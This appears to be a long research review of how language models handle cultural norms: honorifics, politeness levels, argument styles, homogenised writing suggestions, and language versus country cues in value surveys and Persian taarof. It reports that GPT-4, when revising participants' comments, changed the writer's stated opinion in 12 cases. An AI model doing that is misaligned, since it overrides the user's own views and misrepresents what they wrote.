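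The overall percentages also don't show who gets the honorifics. When GPT-4o wrote about named people in Hindi, its use of honorifics differed more between famous and infamous people than Wikipedia's does. Wikipedia favours men over women and Indians over foreigners, whereas GPT-4o slightly favoured women and also favoured foreigners. The larger gap between famous and infamous people may come from the prompt, which told the model outright that a person was infamous, something Wikipedia editors aren't told.

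Whether GPT-4o got the treatment of women wrong depends on what counts as the norm. It departed from what Hindi editors do, but those editors may not approve of the difference if someone points it out. Two native speakers of each language, asked which forms they would use for 100 of the people, chose honorifics in about 81% of cases in Hindi and 91% in Bengali, somewhat more often than Wikipedia's editors did. The norm also varies by genre. In a pilot study, newspapers used honorifics for almost everyone, so a model that does the same may have learned the habits of journalists.

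### Levels of speech in Javanese and Korean

Javanese has four main levels of speech, from the informal *ngoko* to the most refined, *krama alus*. A student might address a teacher in *krama alus* and get *ngoko* in return. In *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025) tested models on classifying sentences by level, translating between levels and writing conversations like this one. The models struggled with most levels and favoured certain ones, which would obscure the differences of rank that the levels are meant to mark.

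In Korean, the ending of a sentence can mark its level of politeness. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) studied assistants for cars, where a manufacturer may want the same level of formality throughout. They told 11 models to use one of three levels: *hae* (for close friends and family), *haeyo* (polite but informal) or *hapsyo* (formal). They also had eight models judge whether replies used the right level, and compared these judgments with those of human annotators.

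| | *Hae* | *Haeyo* | *Hapsyo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that kept to the required level | 87% | 55% | 66% |
| Judges' agreement with people | 81% | 71% | 56% |
| Agreement after a check of sentence endings | 91% | 93% | 97% |

The models rarely had trouble with casual speech, but they confused the two polite levels, both when writing and when judging. Three of the judges agreed with people on only 39% of the replies meant to be in *hapsyo*. A judge that approved every reply would get the same score, because 21 of the 54 replies were in *hapsyo*. A simple program that looks for endings from the wrong level fixed most of these errors. For example, GPT-5-mini's agreement on *hapsyo* rose from 48% to 100%.

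Models from Korean companies did not always do well. Kanana, a fairly small model from Kakao, kept to *haeyo* in 7% of its replies, compared with 86% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scoring was strict, since one sentence in another level failed the whole reply. That rule suits a manufacturer with a house style, but Jeong and colleagues did not measure how consistently Koreans keep to one level in conversation. A model that mixed the two polite levels did not follow the instruction, but whether it broke a Korean norm is unclear without that measurement.

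### What native speakers think of the messages

A message can be grammatical and still sound wrong to its reader. For *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 write Japanese translations of five emails from American employees to their supervisors. In the emails, the employees made a request, refused an invitation, disagreed, apologised and gave thanks. One prompt only asked for a translation, another identified the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and the most detailed one also explained Japanese business etiquette.

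With the plain prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added a respectful suffix such as *-san*. When the prompt identified the reader, the model switched to the family name, and with the etiquette lesson it also used job titles. Fifty native speakers rated the emails' appropriateness from 1 to 7. The average was 5.52 with the plain prompt, 5.72 when the prompt identified the reader, and 5.83 with the etiquette lesson. Most of the improvement came from identifying the reader, and the difference between the two longer prompts could be due to chance.

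One change is harder to count as an improvement. In the English email, an employee asked for two more days to finish a report because a colleague's dashboard was out of date. With the etiquette lesson in the prompt, the Japanese version mentioned the employee's own "failure to check properly". Self-criticism is a recognised way of softening a request in Japanese, but here the model added a mistake that was not in the English email. It may have done so because the prompt said that junior staff apologise more often.

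The ratings can't show whether Japanese employees would go that far, because the study included no emails by Japanese writers. The politeness question also covered whether an email was "sufficient" as well as appropriate, so it detects too little politeness better than too much. As with the feedback on poems, readers may approve of a message that few of them would write.

In *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026), native speakers ranked three model-written replies to each of ten messages. For one reply, the model had only the basic information. For another, it was also told to consider the relationship, the channel and the tone. For the third, the system first identified missing facts about the situation and could ask the user one question. Nine Chinese speakers ranked the third version best, with an average rank of 1.61, compared with 2.08 for the version with general advice and 2.31 for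 the basic one. Three Japanese speakers showed no clear preference, but that is too small a group to reveal much about Japanese.

The Chinese result suggests that models sometimes seem ignorant of a culture when they only lack information about the situation. A native speaker who didn't know whether a deadline was flexible, or who else would read the reply, would also have trouble finding the right tone. But people compared the models' replies only with one another, so this study also lacks a human baseline.

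### Is the theory of politeness itself Western?

Many of these studies borrow their ideas of politeness from Brown and Levinson. They add distance ($D$), the listener's power ($P$) and the size of the imposition ($R$) to get the weight ($W$) of a threat to someone's face:

$$W = D + P + R$$

A heavier threat calls for more softening.

Yoshiko Matsumoto, in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face* (1988), objected that Japanese does not fit the theory that people use politeness to soften threats to each other's self-image. Even "Today is Saturday", which imposes on nobody, has plain, polite and very formal versions, and a speaker must choose one. Sachiko Ide's *Formal Forms and Discernment* (1989) describes such choices as *wakimae*, or discernment, which means recognising one's place in a situation and speaking accordingly. On this view, an honorific isn't a tactic for softening a threat.

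Matsumoto also questioned the idea of negative face, the wish to be left free to act, because it assumes an individual guarding a private territory. Yueguo Gu similarly observed in *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese* (1990) that when a Chinese host keeps pressing an invitation, the guest ordinarily takes it as sincerity, even though it would seem to restrict the guest's freedom. The Iranian host with the chocolate was doing much the same, and the non-Iranian who objected was defending the freedom that the theory treats as universal.

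Brown and Levinson drew on Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language, as well as English, and they allowed the details of face to vary between cultures. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato defended the theory in *Universal Politeness Theory* (2004), arguing that the formula can explain Japanese honorifics. When an employee tells a director that it is Saturday, $R$ is close to zero, but $D$ and $P$ are large, so the total is high enough to call for an honorific. Leaving it out would damage the director's face.

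This reply explains the honorific, but a single total seems too crude. If the weight is high enough for an honorific, it is unclear why the employee doesn't also apologise for mentioning the day. The critics' account also has a gap, because people sometimes choose honorifics for effect. Mukherjee and colleagues note that Indian cricket fans may drop the honorifics they normally use for players when the team loses. These fans know the rule and break it to make a point. Honorifics therefore seem to follow social rules that speakers can also exploit.

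Benchmarks can still use Brown and Levinson's categories to describe what a speaker did. Declining help so as not to be a burden fits negative politeness well enough in both Tehran and London. But the categories cannot determine the right response, because counting softeners does not show whether the passenger should pay for the taxi. Comparing totals across languages is even riskier, because Brown and Levinson list honorifics among the strategies of negative politeness. A benchmark that counted each honorific would rate an ordinary remark in Korean as more deferential than its English equivalent, even though the speaker had only followed the grammar. Tenzer and colleagues used a different coding scheme and still had to add categories for Japanese, including self-deprecation.

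Comparing a model with speakers of the same language in the same situation is safer, but some tests take their answers from reference books instead. Farhansyah and colleagues drew their Javanese sentences from a dictionary and etiquette guides. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a Japanese test whose first version contains items its creators wrote from standard works on honorifics and indirect refusals. Native speakers have yet to annotate these items independently. Such tests can identify plainly rude models, but people don't always speak as the books recommend, so a model could get every item right and still sound stiffer than ordinary speakers do.

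## Do models argue as members of a community argue?

People who agree about what is polite can still disagree about what makes a good argument. Suppose a colleague proposes moving the weekly meeting to eight on Monday morning, and you object. Your community may have norms about:

- how directly to disagree ("That won't work" or "I wonder whether everyone could be there by then")
- where to put the main claim, before the reasons or after them
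- what counts as evidence, such as attendance figures, the director's opinion or a story about a colleague with small children
- whether to concede a point, for example that Mondays are quiet
- whether to try to win or to look for a time that suits everybody

To judge whether a model follows such norms, we first need to know how people in different communities actually argue, and the best-known account of this may itself be a caricature.

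### Straight lines and circles

In the 1960s, teachers at American universities complained that foreign students who had mastered English sentence structure still wrote essays that lacked focus or organisation. Kaplan (1966), in *Cultural thought patterns in intercultural education*, argued that each culture has its own way of ordering ideas, which students carry over into English. He examined 598 compositions by foreign students to support this claim. In his account, an English paragraph runs in a straight line from a general statement to its supporting examples, or the other way round. He described Arabic speakers as building paragraphs from parallel statements joined by words such as "and" and "but", and some "Oriental" writing as circling its subject without addressing it directly.

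The evidence for this was thin. Kaplan's "Oriental" group combined speakers of Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and other languages, many of them unrelated. His example of a linear English paragraph came from the Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay, and many American students' writing would also look disorganised by comparison. The foreign students were writing in a second language, so a string of clauses joined by "and" may reflect limited English rather than an Arabic way of thinking.

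The article started the field of contrastive rhetoric, which compares writing across languages and cultures. In *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric*, Connor (2002) recounts the criticism that followed. Ryuko Kubota objected that the field divides the world into East and West and makes Western writing look superior. Vivian Zamel objected that it treats cultures as separate and predictable. Connor, who works in the field, replies that researchers also trace differences to schooling, genre and readers' expectations. She cites the linguist Deborah Tannen's warning that ignoring cultural differences leads to misunderstanding, and so to discrimination of another kind.

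Later studies of professional writing give little support to the idea that Chinese texts are circular. Connor describes a study of 20 Chinese sales letters that all developed in a straight line. Another study compared reports of the same news story in 14 newspapers from Hong Kong and mainland China, and found that some reports in each language led with the main point while others built up to it. Chinese business letters did delay their requests more than English ones, but the researcher attributed this to the relationship between the companies, not to the language. Finnish scientists also put their main point later than native English speakers did, so delaying it is a poor way to tell Eastern from Western writers. The circular Chinese essay may not even be a caricature by Perkins's definition.

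Connor suggests that the straight line may show what English speakers regard as coherent, whether or not their own writing follows it.

The evidence for a difference is better for Japanese. Suzuki (2010), in *Forms of written arguments*, analysed arguments by 239 Japanese and 90 American students and found the Japanese ones more indirect and more succinct. The signs of indirectness were putting the central claim near the end and giving no reason for it. The second was included because a cautious writer might prefer not to spell things out, but it is harder to accept, since a blunt demand like "Ban it" also gives no reason. Earlier research was mixed, and in one comparison of spoken arguments, Asian participants were unexpectedly the most likely to reason from general principles to particular cases.

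The personal web page *Contrastive Rhetoric* still presents Kaplan's scheme as fact, describing English speakers as direct and Asians as indirect. A model trained on pages like this could pick up the idea that Chinese writers argue in circles without learning it from any Chinese writer. Its essays would then pass a test based on Kaplan's scheme.

### Who avoids an argument?

Another stereotype is that East Asians avoid arguments to preserve harmony. The communication researcher Dale Hample and his colleagues have tested ideas like this by giving the same questionnaires to people in different countries. *Chinese Understanding Of Interpersonal Arguing* (2014) compares 235 first-year students in Guangzhou with 192 to about 420 students at the University of Maryland, depending on the questionnaire.

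The Chinese students reported being more willing to argue than the Americans and less inclined to avoid it. They were also more cooperative and less interested in arguing to dominate or to show who they were. But they felt more stressed and persecuted during conflicts, and saw arguing as less civil. These results fit neither the stereotype nor its reverse, that of people who simply enjoy a fight. The sample may partly explain them, because 212 of the 235 were studying law, which probably attracts people who like to argue.

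Other surveys make it harder still to divide the world into argumentative Westerners and harmonious Easterners:

- Hample and Anagondahalli (2015), in *Understandings of Arguing in India and the United States*, found that Indians saw arguing as less civil than Americans did and felt more personally bothered by it.
- Hample and Rapanta (2015), in *Orientations to Interpersonal Arguing in the United Arab Emirates*, found similarities between 157 residents of the Emirates and people in the United States, China and India.
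- *A Test of the Relationship between Argumentativeness and Individualism/Collectivism* (2016) reports that 261 Finns were less argumentative than 412 Americans, which is a difference within the West.

The usual explanation, that individualists like to argue and collectivists don't, also has mixed support. It held in the comparison of Finland and the United States. But in *The effects of self-construal and religiousness on argumentativeness*, Croucher, Oommen and colleagues surveyed 2,344 Christians and Muslims in France, Britain and the United States, and found that the links between argumentativeness and how people see themselves in relation to others were the opposite of what they had predicted.

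These are all self-reports, so they are subject to the reference-group effect and can't rule out that Chinese people argue less than Americans. But they give no reason to assume this in a test of language models.

### Balance, or logic and facts?

In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025) compared two styles of argument. They call an argument logical if it takes a side and supports it step by step, and dialectical if it considers opposing views and looks for a middle ground. Earlier psychological research suggested that Americans would prefer the logical style and Indians the dialectical one.

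The researchers had GPT-4 write both kinds of comment in reply to Reddit threads that were hostile to gay people or Muslims. They showed 99 Indian and American participants pairs of comments, one of each kind, and asked which was more constructive. GPT-4 judged similar pairs.

Participants and GPT-4 both preferred the dialectical comment, but GPT-4 picked it more often, 84% of the time compared with 68%. Balance and politeness each made up about a quarter of the reasons GPT-4 selected, compared with 18% of the reasons people selected. People put more weight on logic and facts than GPT-4 did.

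Americans chose the dialectical comment in 73% of cases and Indians in 65%, although Indians were predicted to choose it more often. A gap of this size could be due to chance. A model that followed the textbook account, giving Americans blunt, one-sided arguments and Indians balanced ones, would have suited these participants worse.

The comments may have differed in more than style. In one printed pair, both were supposed to criticize Islam, but the logical comment blames "Islamic society" for bigotry, while the dialectical one says that people should oppose extremism and not Muslims. Anyone who chose the dialectical comment may have preferred its milder opinion. Four of the six sentences in the logical comment begin with "Honestly", "Frankly", "Manifestly" or "Evidently", which sounds more like a parody of forceful argument than a Reddit user. Comments by real people in each style would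 have made a fairer comparison.

### What a model does to a person's argument

Shahid and colleagues then asked another 103 people in the two countries to write constructive comments. Some wrote alone, while the others wrote a draft and chose from a list of instructions for GPT-4 to revise it. Only 12% of the instructions they chose asked for balance and a middle ground (10% among Indians and 14% among Americans), compared with 23% for logic and facts. People apparently admired balance in other people's comments more than they wanted it in their own.

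The table compares the drafts with the final versions for the 87 comments in which participants used GPT-4's suggestions.

| Average | Draft | Final comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 49 | 73 |
| Positive sentiment (−1 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Politeness score | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| SMOG reading index | 5.9 | 14.8 |

The rise in the last row means that the revised comments were harder to read, because the SMOG index estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. Shahid and colleagues treat the rise as an improvement in readability. The formula works best on much longer texts, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the increase is consistent with complaints from participants who rejected or regenerated suggestions because they were "essay-like" or "HR-sounding".

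Other people did find the comments more constructive. They preferred comments written with GPT-4's help to unaided ones in 64% of comparisons, and comments written entirely by GPT-4 in 74%. Like the feedback on poems, these preferences show what readers approve of, not how members of either community usually argue.

In 12 cases, GPT-4 changed the opinion the writer had expressed, so a writer who wants to disagree politely may end up with a comment that no longer disagrees. One Indian participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed legalising same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 rewrote the comment in favour of legalisation. Another had called Muslims "hardcore", which GPT-4 changed to "deep-seated religious commitment". GPT-4 exaggerated the views of American parties when asked to describe them, but here it made individuals sound more moderate than they were.

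The comments people wrote with GPT-4 were no more alike than the unaided ones, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.42 compared with 0.41. The Indians and Americans also didn't differ on the researchers' measures of constructive language. However, the two groups replied to different threads, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 made Indian and American arguments more alike.

### When the suggestions come first

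In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused.

With the suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country 83.5% of the time, down from 90.6% without suggestions. Texts also became more alike within each country. The result probably differs from Shahid and colleagues' because their participants had to write a draft before getting any help, whereas GPT-4o's suggestions appeared while people were still deciding what to say.

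With suggestions, Indians' writing became more similar to that of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans' writing became more similar to that of unaided Indians by 0.12. The larger shift among Indians supports the title's claim about Western styles, but Indians also accepted more help. GPT-4o supplied 53% of their text and 42% of the Americans', so their writing would be expected to shift more even if the suggestions were equally foreign to both groups.

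The request for leave is the task closest to an argument, because the writer has to persuade somebody. The classifier identified the writer's country for 82.9% of the emails written without suggestions but only 60% of those written with them. Answering "Indian" every time would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions, so the suggestions had removed nearly everything the classifier could use.

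It is less clear that the suggestions changed how people argued. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for the email included the words "finds you well", and a few such stock phrases could make emails look alike even if Indians and Americans still gave different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues closely read the other three kinds of text, but not the emails. They found, for example, that descriptions of the festival of Diwali lost details of worship and gained "joyous celebrations". It would be useful to check whether the suggestions changed where people made their request in the email, how they justified it and how much they deferred to the boss.

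### The same edit for every field

Norms of argument also differ between groups that share a language. A computer scientist who moves a paper from a machine learning conference to an education journal may have to change its vocabulary, evidence and order of points. For *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) interviewed ten researchers who do this and asked them to explain the changes in their own papers. One recalled upsetting reviewers with the word "minorities", which marked the writer as an outsider.

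The researchers then measured such norms in paper introductions from 11 computer science communities, using a collection of 81,178 papers. They counted words, looked for tables and figures, and used software to estimate how specialised the vocabulary was, how many sentences contained quantitative evidence, and where the background, aims, methods and results appeared.

Researchers can also use this baseline to check what insiders believe. One interviewee said that language technology researchers care about numbers but doubted that education researchers do. Yet the education papers in the collection had a high share of sentences with quantitative evidence, though the share varied widely between papers. The interviewee may have been thinking of education journals outside computer science. Even so, a model tested against that remark could lose marks for describing the collection's papers correctly.

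Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote introductions from one community for another. The models nearly always brought the vocabulary closer to the new community's. But they changed the other features in the same direction whichever community they were writing for. They shortened the text, mentioned fewer tables and figures, made the prose harder to read and slightly increased the share of quantitative evidence.

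Introductions to machine learning papers average 695 words, compared with 602 in the other communities, so a writer adapting a paper for this field would normally add material. When the researchers chose the original papers at random, however, the GPT model in their main results cut an average of 364 words, Llama cut 186 and Mistral cut 106. The resulting introductions would have the field's vocabulary but not its usual length, and a reader who judged by the terminology might not notice.

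Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models homogenise writing. The models compress the text and use one structure for every field, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they know nothing about the fields. They may shorten whatever they rewrite. Having them write introductions from a list of results, with no text to shorten, would help show whether the cause is a habit of editing or ignorance of the norm. The models are also small or old by current standards, and the researchers gave them no examples of papers from the target field.

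### Testing models against people's own arguments

*Research Borderlands* compares models' output with a community's own texts, but those texts are all introductions to computer science papers. The two experiments with Indian and American writers are closer to everyday disagreement, but they examine how models change people's writing and don't test whether a model can argue as an Indian or an American would.

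A direct test would first ask speakers of Chinese, Japanese, Finnish, Arabic and English to respond in their own languages to the same dispute, such as a landlord's refusal to return a deposit. They should write in at least two genres, perhaps a letter to the landlord and a comment for strangers online, because Connor concludes that preferred patterns depend on the genre. Models would get the same tasks, once with no community named and once with an instruction to write as a member of the community. Separately, researchers would ask the models how people in each community usually argue.

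Coders who didn't know who wrote each text would mark where the main claim comes, what evidence supports it, whether the writer concedes anything and how openly the writer disagrees. If 30% of Chinese writers and 20% of English speakers left the main claim until last, a model that did so in 90% of its Chinese letters and 5% of its English ones would be exaggerating the difference. Finnish would be a particularly useful check, because a model that had learned Kaplan's division between East and West would probably have Finns argue like Americans, whereas research on Finnish scientists suggests that they might make their main point later.

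The study would also need judges from each community, since a letter can have its claim in the usual place and still be badly argued. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose that judges of literary interpretations rate how well the evidence supports a reading separately from whether they agree with it. Applied to arguments, separate ratings would prevent a judge's dislike of an opinion from counting against how it was defended. They also recommend adapting the criteria to each language and checking that the scores are comparable before combining them.

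The human texts should be recent, because norms of argument change. Connor and a colleague found that job application letters by Finnish, Flemish and American writers became more alike over ten years, well before people could ask a chatbot for help. But many people now write with a model's help, so the researchers would have to watch participants write, or at least block such help, to avoid comparing the models partly with model-written text.

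## Does the norm come with the language or with the country's name?

A user in Tehran who wants help answering an invitation can write to an assistant in Persian, or write in English and mention that the host is Iranian. Either gives the model a cue about whose norms apply. The language may lead the model to follow habits it learned from Persian text, while the country's name may lead it to use what it learned about Iran, including what outsiders have written in English.

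An experiment that changes the language and the country together can't show which one caused a difference in the answers. Most of the gap in conscientiousness that Niszczota and colleagues found between the Americans and South Koreans GPT-4 simulated, for example, came from the language of the questionnaire. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary each one while keeping the other fixed, and compare both sets of answers with a human baseline.

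### Chinese answers and English answers

In the best-known study of language alone, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and in English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent (giving more weight to relationships with other people) and more holistic (focused more on context) than its answers in English, which were more independent and analytic. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern.

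MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, describes these answers as reflecting values common in China and the United States. But a difference between GPT's answers in two languages only shows that the language has an effect. GPT's answers could be more interdependent in Chinese than in English and still be much less, or much more, interdependent than Chinese people's answers.

The effect may also depend on the model and the test. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding, arguing that such tendencies are fragile. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) combined English and Chinese prompts with instructions to answer as an American, as a Chinese person or as nobody in particular, and compared the results with human survey scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 responded to both language and persona, and could come acceptably close to either country's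 scores. GPT-5 and two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, stayed close to the US scores, and neither the Chinese language nor the Chinese persona brought them close to China's.

### Eleven languages and eleven countries

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested the two cues on a larger scale. They put 63 questions to ten models from around 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Of these questions, 39 came from the World Values Survey and 24 from a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism. The researchers paired each of 11 languages with one country, such as Portuguese with Brazil, and used three kinds of prompt:

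- **Language only:** in Portuguese, asking for the perspective of "a human"
- **Language and country:** in Portuguese, asking for the perspective of a Brazilian person
- **English and country:** in English, asking for the perspective of a Brazilian person

The prompt included the words "a human" because, without them, GPT-4 sometimes answered that leisure was not at all important, since an AI doesn't need any.

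| Average correlation with people's answers | Language only | Language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across countries, six Hofstede dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Across countries, 23 World Values Survey questions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Across questions, within the named country | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The first two rows give pattern accuracy. Accuracy was poor with the language alone and best when the country was named in English. All ten models showed this order on both surveys.

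Changing the language changed the answers, but often in the wrong direction. On the Hofstede questions, the models' answers varied more between countries when only the language changed than when English prompts named the country. Translation may explain part of this. The German version of the World Values Survey renders "having casual sex" as sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal, marital relationship. A model could give different answers in the two languages because the questions are different. These differences in wording should have helped the local-language prompts, because the human respondents read the same translations, yet the English prompts still produced the better rankings.

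Individualism was a partial exception. When language was the only cue, the models' pattern accuracy averaged 0.36, and GPT-4o reached 0.79. Answers in Chinese were the least individualist and answers in Dutch and English the most, which roughly matches Hofstede's scores for China, the Netherlands and the United States. This match with a human baseline gives some support to Lu and colleagues' finding about social orientation. But the correlation was negative for Mistral and Qwen, and on power distance (how far people accept unequal power) the models averaged about zero.

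The Hofstede survey is a limited baseline because, as *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) points out, its manual allows comparisons only between samples matched on everything but nationality. A language model can hardly meet that condition. The World Values Survey results avoid this problem and put the prompts in the same order, though with smaller differences.

In the last row of the table, the local language is no longer a disadvantage, possibly because each language slightly shifts how a model uses rating scales. If Turkish prompts made a model choose higher numbers on every question, the pattern across its Turkish answers would stay the same, but Turkey would be in the wrong place relative to Germany.

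Even the best prompts often failed to produce the named country's values. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and at 0.72 with those of Americans. Keeping the Indian persona but switching to Hindi raised the correlation with Indians only to 0.33. The models generally matched people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States best, whatever the prompt.

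Naming a country can also produce a caricature. When asked to answer as a Dutch person, Gemini described its ideal job as running bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade". Rigouts Terryn and Bulté mention these replies as occasional oddities, and a study that kept only the numerical ratings would miss them.

Models may store knowledge of how cultures compare mainly in English. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models also produced better everyday cultural knowledge in English, even about Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic cultures.

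### More variation, but little more accuracy

The studies of values suggest that using the local language would make little difference on everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues tested this in 16 of their 90 societies, using 30 scenes and the translations from the original survey. Every prompt named the society, so only the language changed.

| | Size ratio, English | Size ratio, local language | Pattern accuracy, English | Pattern accuracy, local language |
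|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using local languages instead of English removed between 22% and 69% of the missing variation between societies. Claude's answers, for example, understated the real differences by 59% in English and by 18% in the local languages, but their pattern accuracy rose by only 0.04. The larger differences are therefore weak evidence that Claude drew on better knowledge of each society.

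The differences between countries could again come from the rating scales. If a model tends to give higher ratings in Portuguese than in German, it will rate Brazil and Germany differently when asked about each in its own language, even if it has learned nothing about their norms. To check this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When every question is in Turkish, any effect of Turkish on the ratings is the same for all four countries, so it can't explain differences between them.

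GPT-5.4's size ratio rose from 0.36 in English to 0.75 when each society had its own language. When all four societies shared a language other than English, the average ratio was no higher than in English. So the extra variation appeared only when the languages differed, which is consistent with the languages shifting the ratings. For Claude, more than half of the increase appeared even when the societies shared a non-English language. GPT-5 showed no increase in this smaller test.

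The researchers then checked whether the extra variation matched real differences. They calculated how many points each model's estimates moved, on average, for each point of difference in the survey. A model that recovered the differences in full would score 1. With each society in its own language, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.53 for Gemini. It hardly changed for Claude and fell from 0.35 to 0.28 for GPT-5. The two gains were only about one standard error each, small enough to be due to chance.

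Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner test because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation cannot explain a difference between them. On the same measure, the four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. None reproduced the surveyed difference, although the prompts named the countries.

This is only one pair of countries, and the comparison was harder than most. The survey left out the kissing scenes in Saudi Arabia, and kissing is the behaviour on which the models usually rank societies best. Sampling noise in the two countries' averages also pulls the scores towards zero. Still, there is no sign that asking in Arabic helped the models tell one Arabic-speaking society from another.

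### Persian brings out taarof

The language made a much larger difference to Persian ritual politeness. Gohari Sadr and colleagues normally gave models English scenes set "in Iran". They also tried Persian translations and English versions that didn't mention the country.

| Scenes that call for taarof | Change with Persian | Change without "in Iran" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +33.1 points | minimal |
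| DeepSeek V3 | +32.0 points | minimal |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +25.2 points | minimal |
| Llama 3 8B | +12.8 points | −11.7 points |
| Dorna | +11.0 points | −4.5 points |

DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, above the heritage speakers' score on the English scenes but below the native speakers'. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that English prompts did not bring out, even when they mentioned Iran. Their successes in English may have come mostly from ordinary good manners, such as declining a boss's first offer of coffee.

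The smaller models depended more on the country's name and gained less from Persian. Dorna gained least, despite its extra training on Persian, and had learned the ritual much less well than DeepSeek V3.

A Persian prompt may signal the norm through a set phrase as well as through the language itself. In English, "Be my guest this time" sounds like an ordinary offer. An Iranian driver would often say *ghabel nadare*, roughly "it's not worthy of you", which Persian speakers recognise as a courtesy. If a translation contains such a formula, the model can pick up the ritual from the phrase alone. Testing English scenes that quote the Persian formula could show how much of the gain comes from the formula and how much from the rest of the language.

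The experiment also doesn't show whether Persian would work as well without the country's name, because the researchers translated only the scenes set in Iran. These gains are only for scenes that call for taarof, so Persian may also have made the models refuse offers they should have accepted.

### One language, many communities

Persian prompts greatly improved how models handled taarof, while prompts in local languages did little to help them rank societies. These results are compatible because the tasks require different information. A model trained on many Persian conversations can continue one appropriately even if it has not learned how Iranians differ from Germans. Ranking societies on a norm requires comparing them on a common scale, and conversations in a single language rarely contain such comparisons. Prompting in a language may therefore bring out habits of speech without helping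 a model distinguish between the societies that share that language.

This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one ritual and the two experiments used different models. TaarofBench also sets all its scenes in Iran, although people in Afghanistan and Tajikistan speak varieties of Persian too. Researchers could set the taxi scene in Kabul and compare the model's replies with those of Afghan passengers. If the model replied as it did in the Iranian scene but the Afghan passengers replied differently, the language would have led it to use Iranian manners in the wrong place.

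Arabic raises this problem for more than twenty countries. The human baseline, Hofstede's published data, combines the Arab countries into a single entry, so a model could match that entry and suit neither Algerians nor Saudis. The questionnaires also use standard written Arabic, which is shared across countries, whereas people often chat in their local variety. A message in Moroccan Arabic contains a cue to the writer's country that a formal questionnaire lacks, so models might do better with real users than with survey questions, though these experiments did not test that.

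Spanish speakers give similar cues. Many Argentines address a friend as *vos*, and most Spaniards use *vosotros* for a group of friends. A model might recognise the country from such words and still fail to adjust its advice. The language test of everyday norms included Mexico but no other Spanish-speaking society, so it can't show whether models distinguish between the norms of different Spanish-speaking societies. The full survey covers 14 Latin American societies. Researchers could ask models about several of them, first in identical Spanish with only the country's name changed, and then with only local wording as a cue.

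English may be the hardest case, because it is an official or main language in societies with very different values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* uses survey scores for individualism that run from 1.94 in Nigeria to 4.07 in Japan across ten countries. The United States scores 3.52, so the gap between two countries where the study used English covers about three quarters of the range. A Nigerian who asks for advice in standard English gives the model no sign of this difference, and when no society is named, the models' everyday norms are closest to those they attribute to the United States. Mentioning Nigeria tells the model which society is meant, but the answer then depends on what the model has learned about Nigerians, who might not recognise all of it.

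## Where do the distortions come from?

Distortions can come from the text a model learns from, from post-training, or from the wording of a prompt, which affects how much of its knowledge the model uses. For most communities, researchers have compared only the models' final answers with people's. Causes are easier to trace for African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, because researchers have compared both the training text and the models' output with speakers' own usage.

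### Two rules and how to break them

In AAE, "he be walking to school" means he usually walks to school. Linguists call this habitual "be". A speaker who sees him on his way this morning could say "he walking to school", with no form of "be". An outsider who thinks "be" is the AAE version of "is" might write "he be walking to school right now", which breaks the rule.

Another rule is negative concord, in which several negatives express a single negation. "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems", so a model that responds as if the speaker has problems has misinterpreted the sentence.

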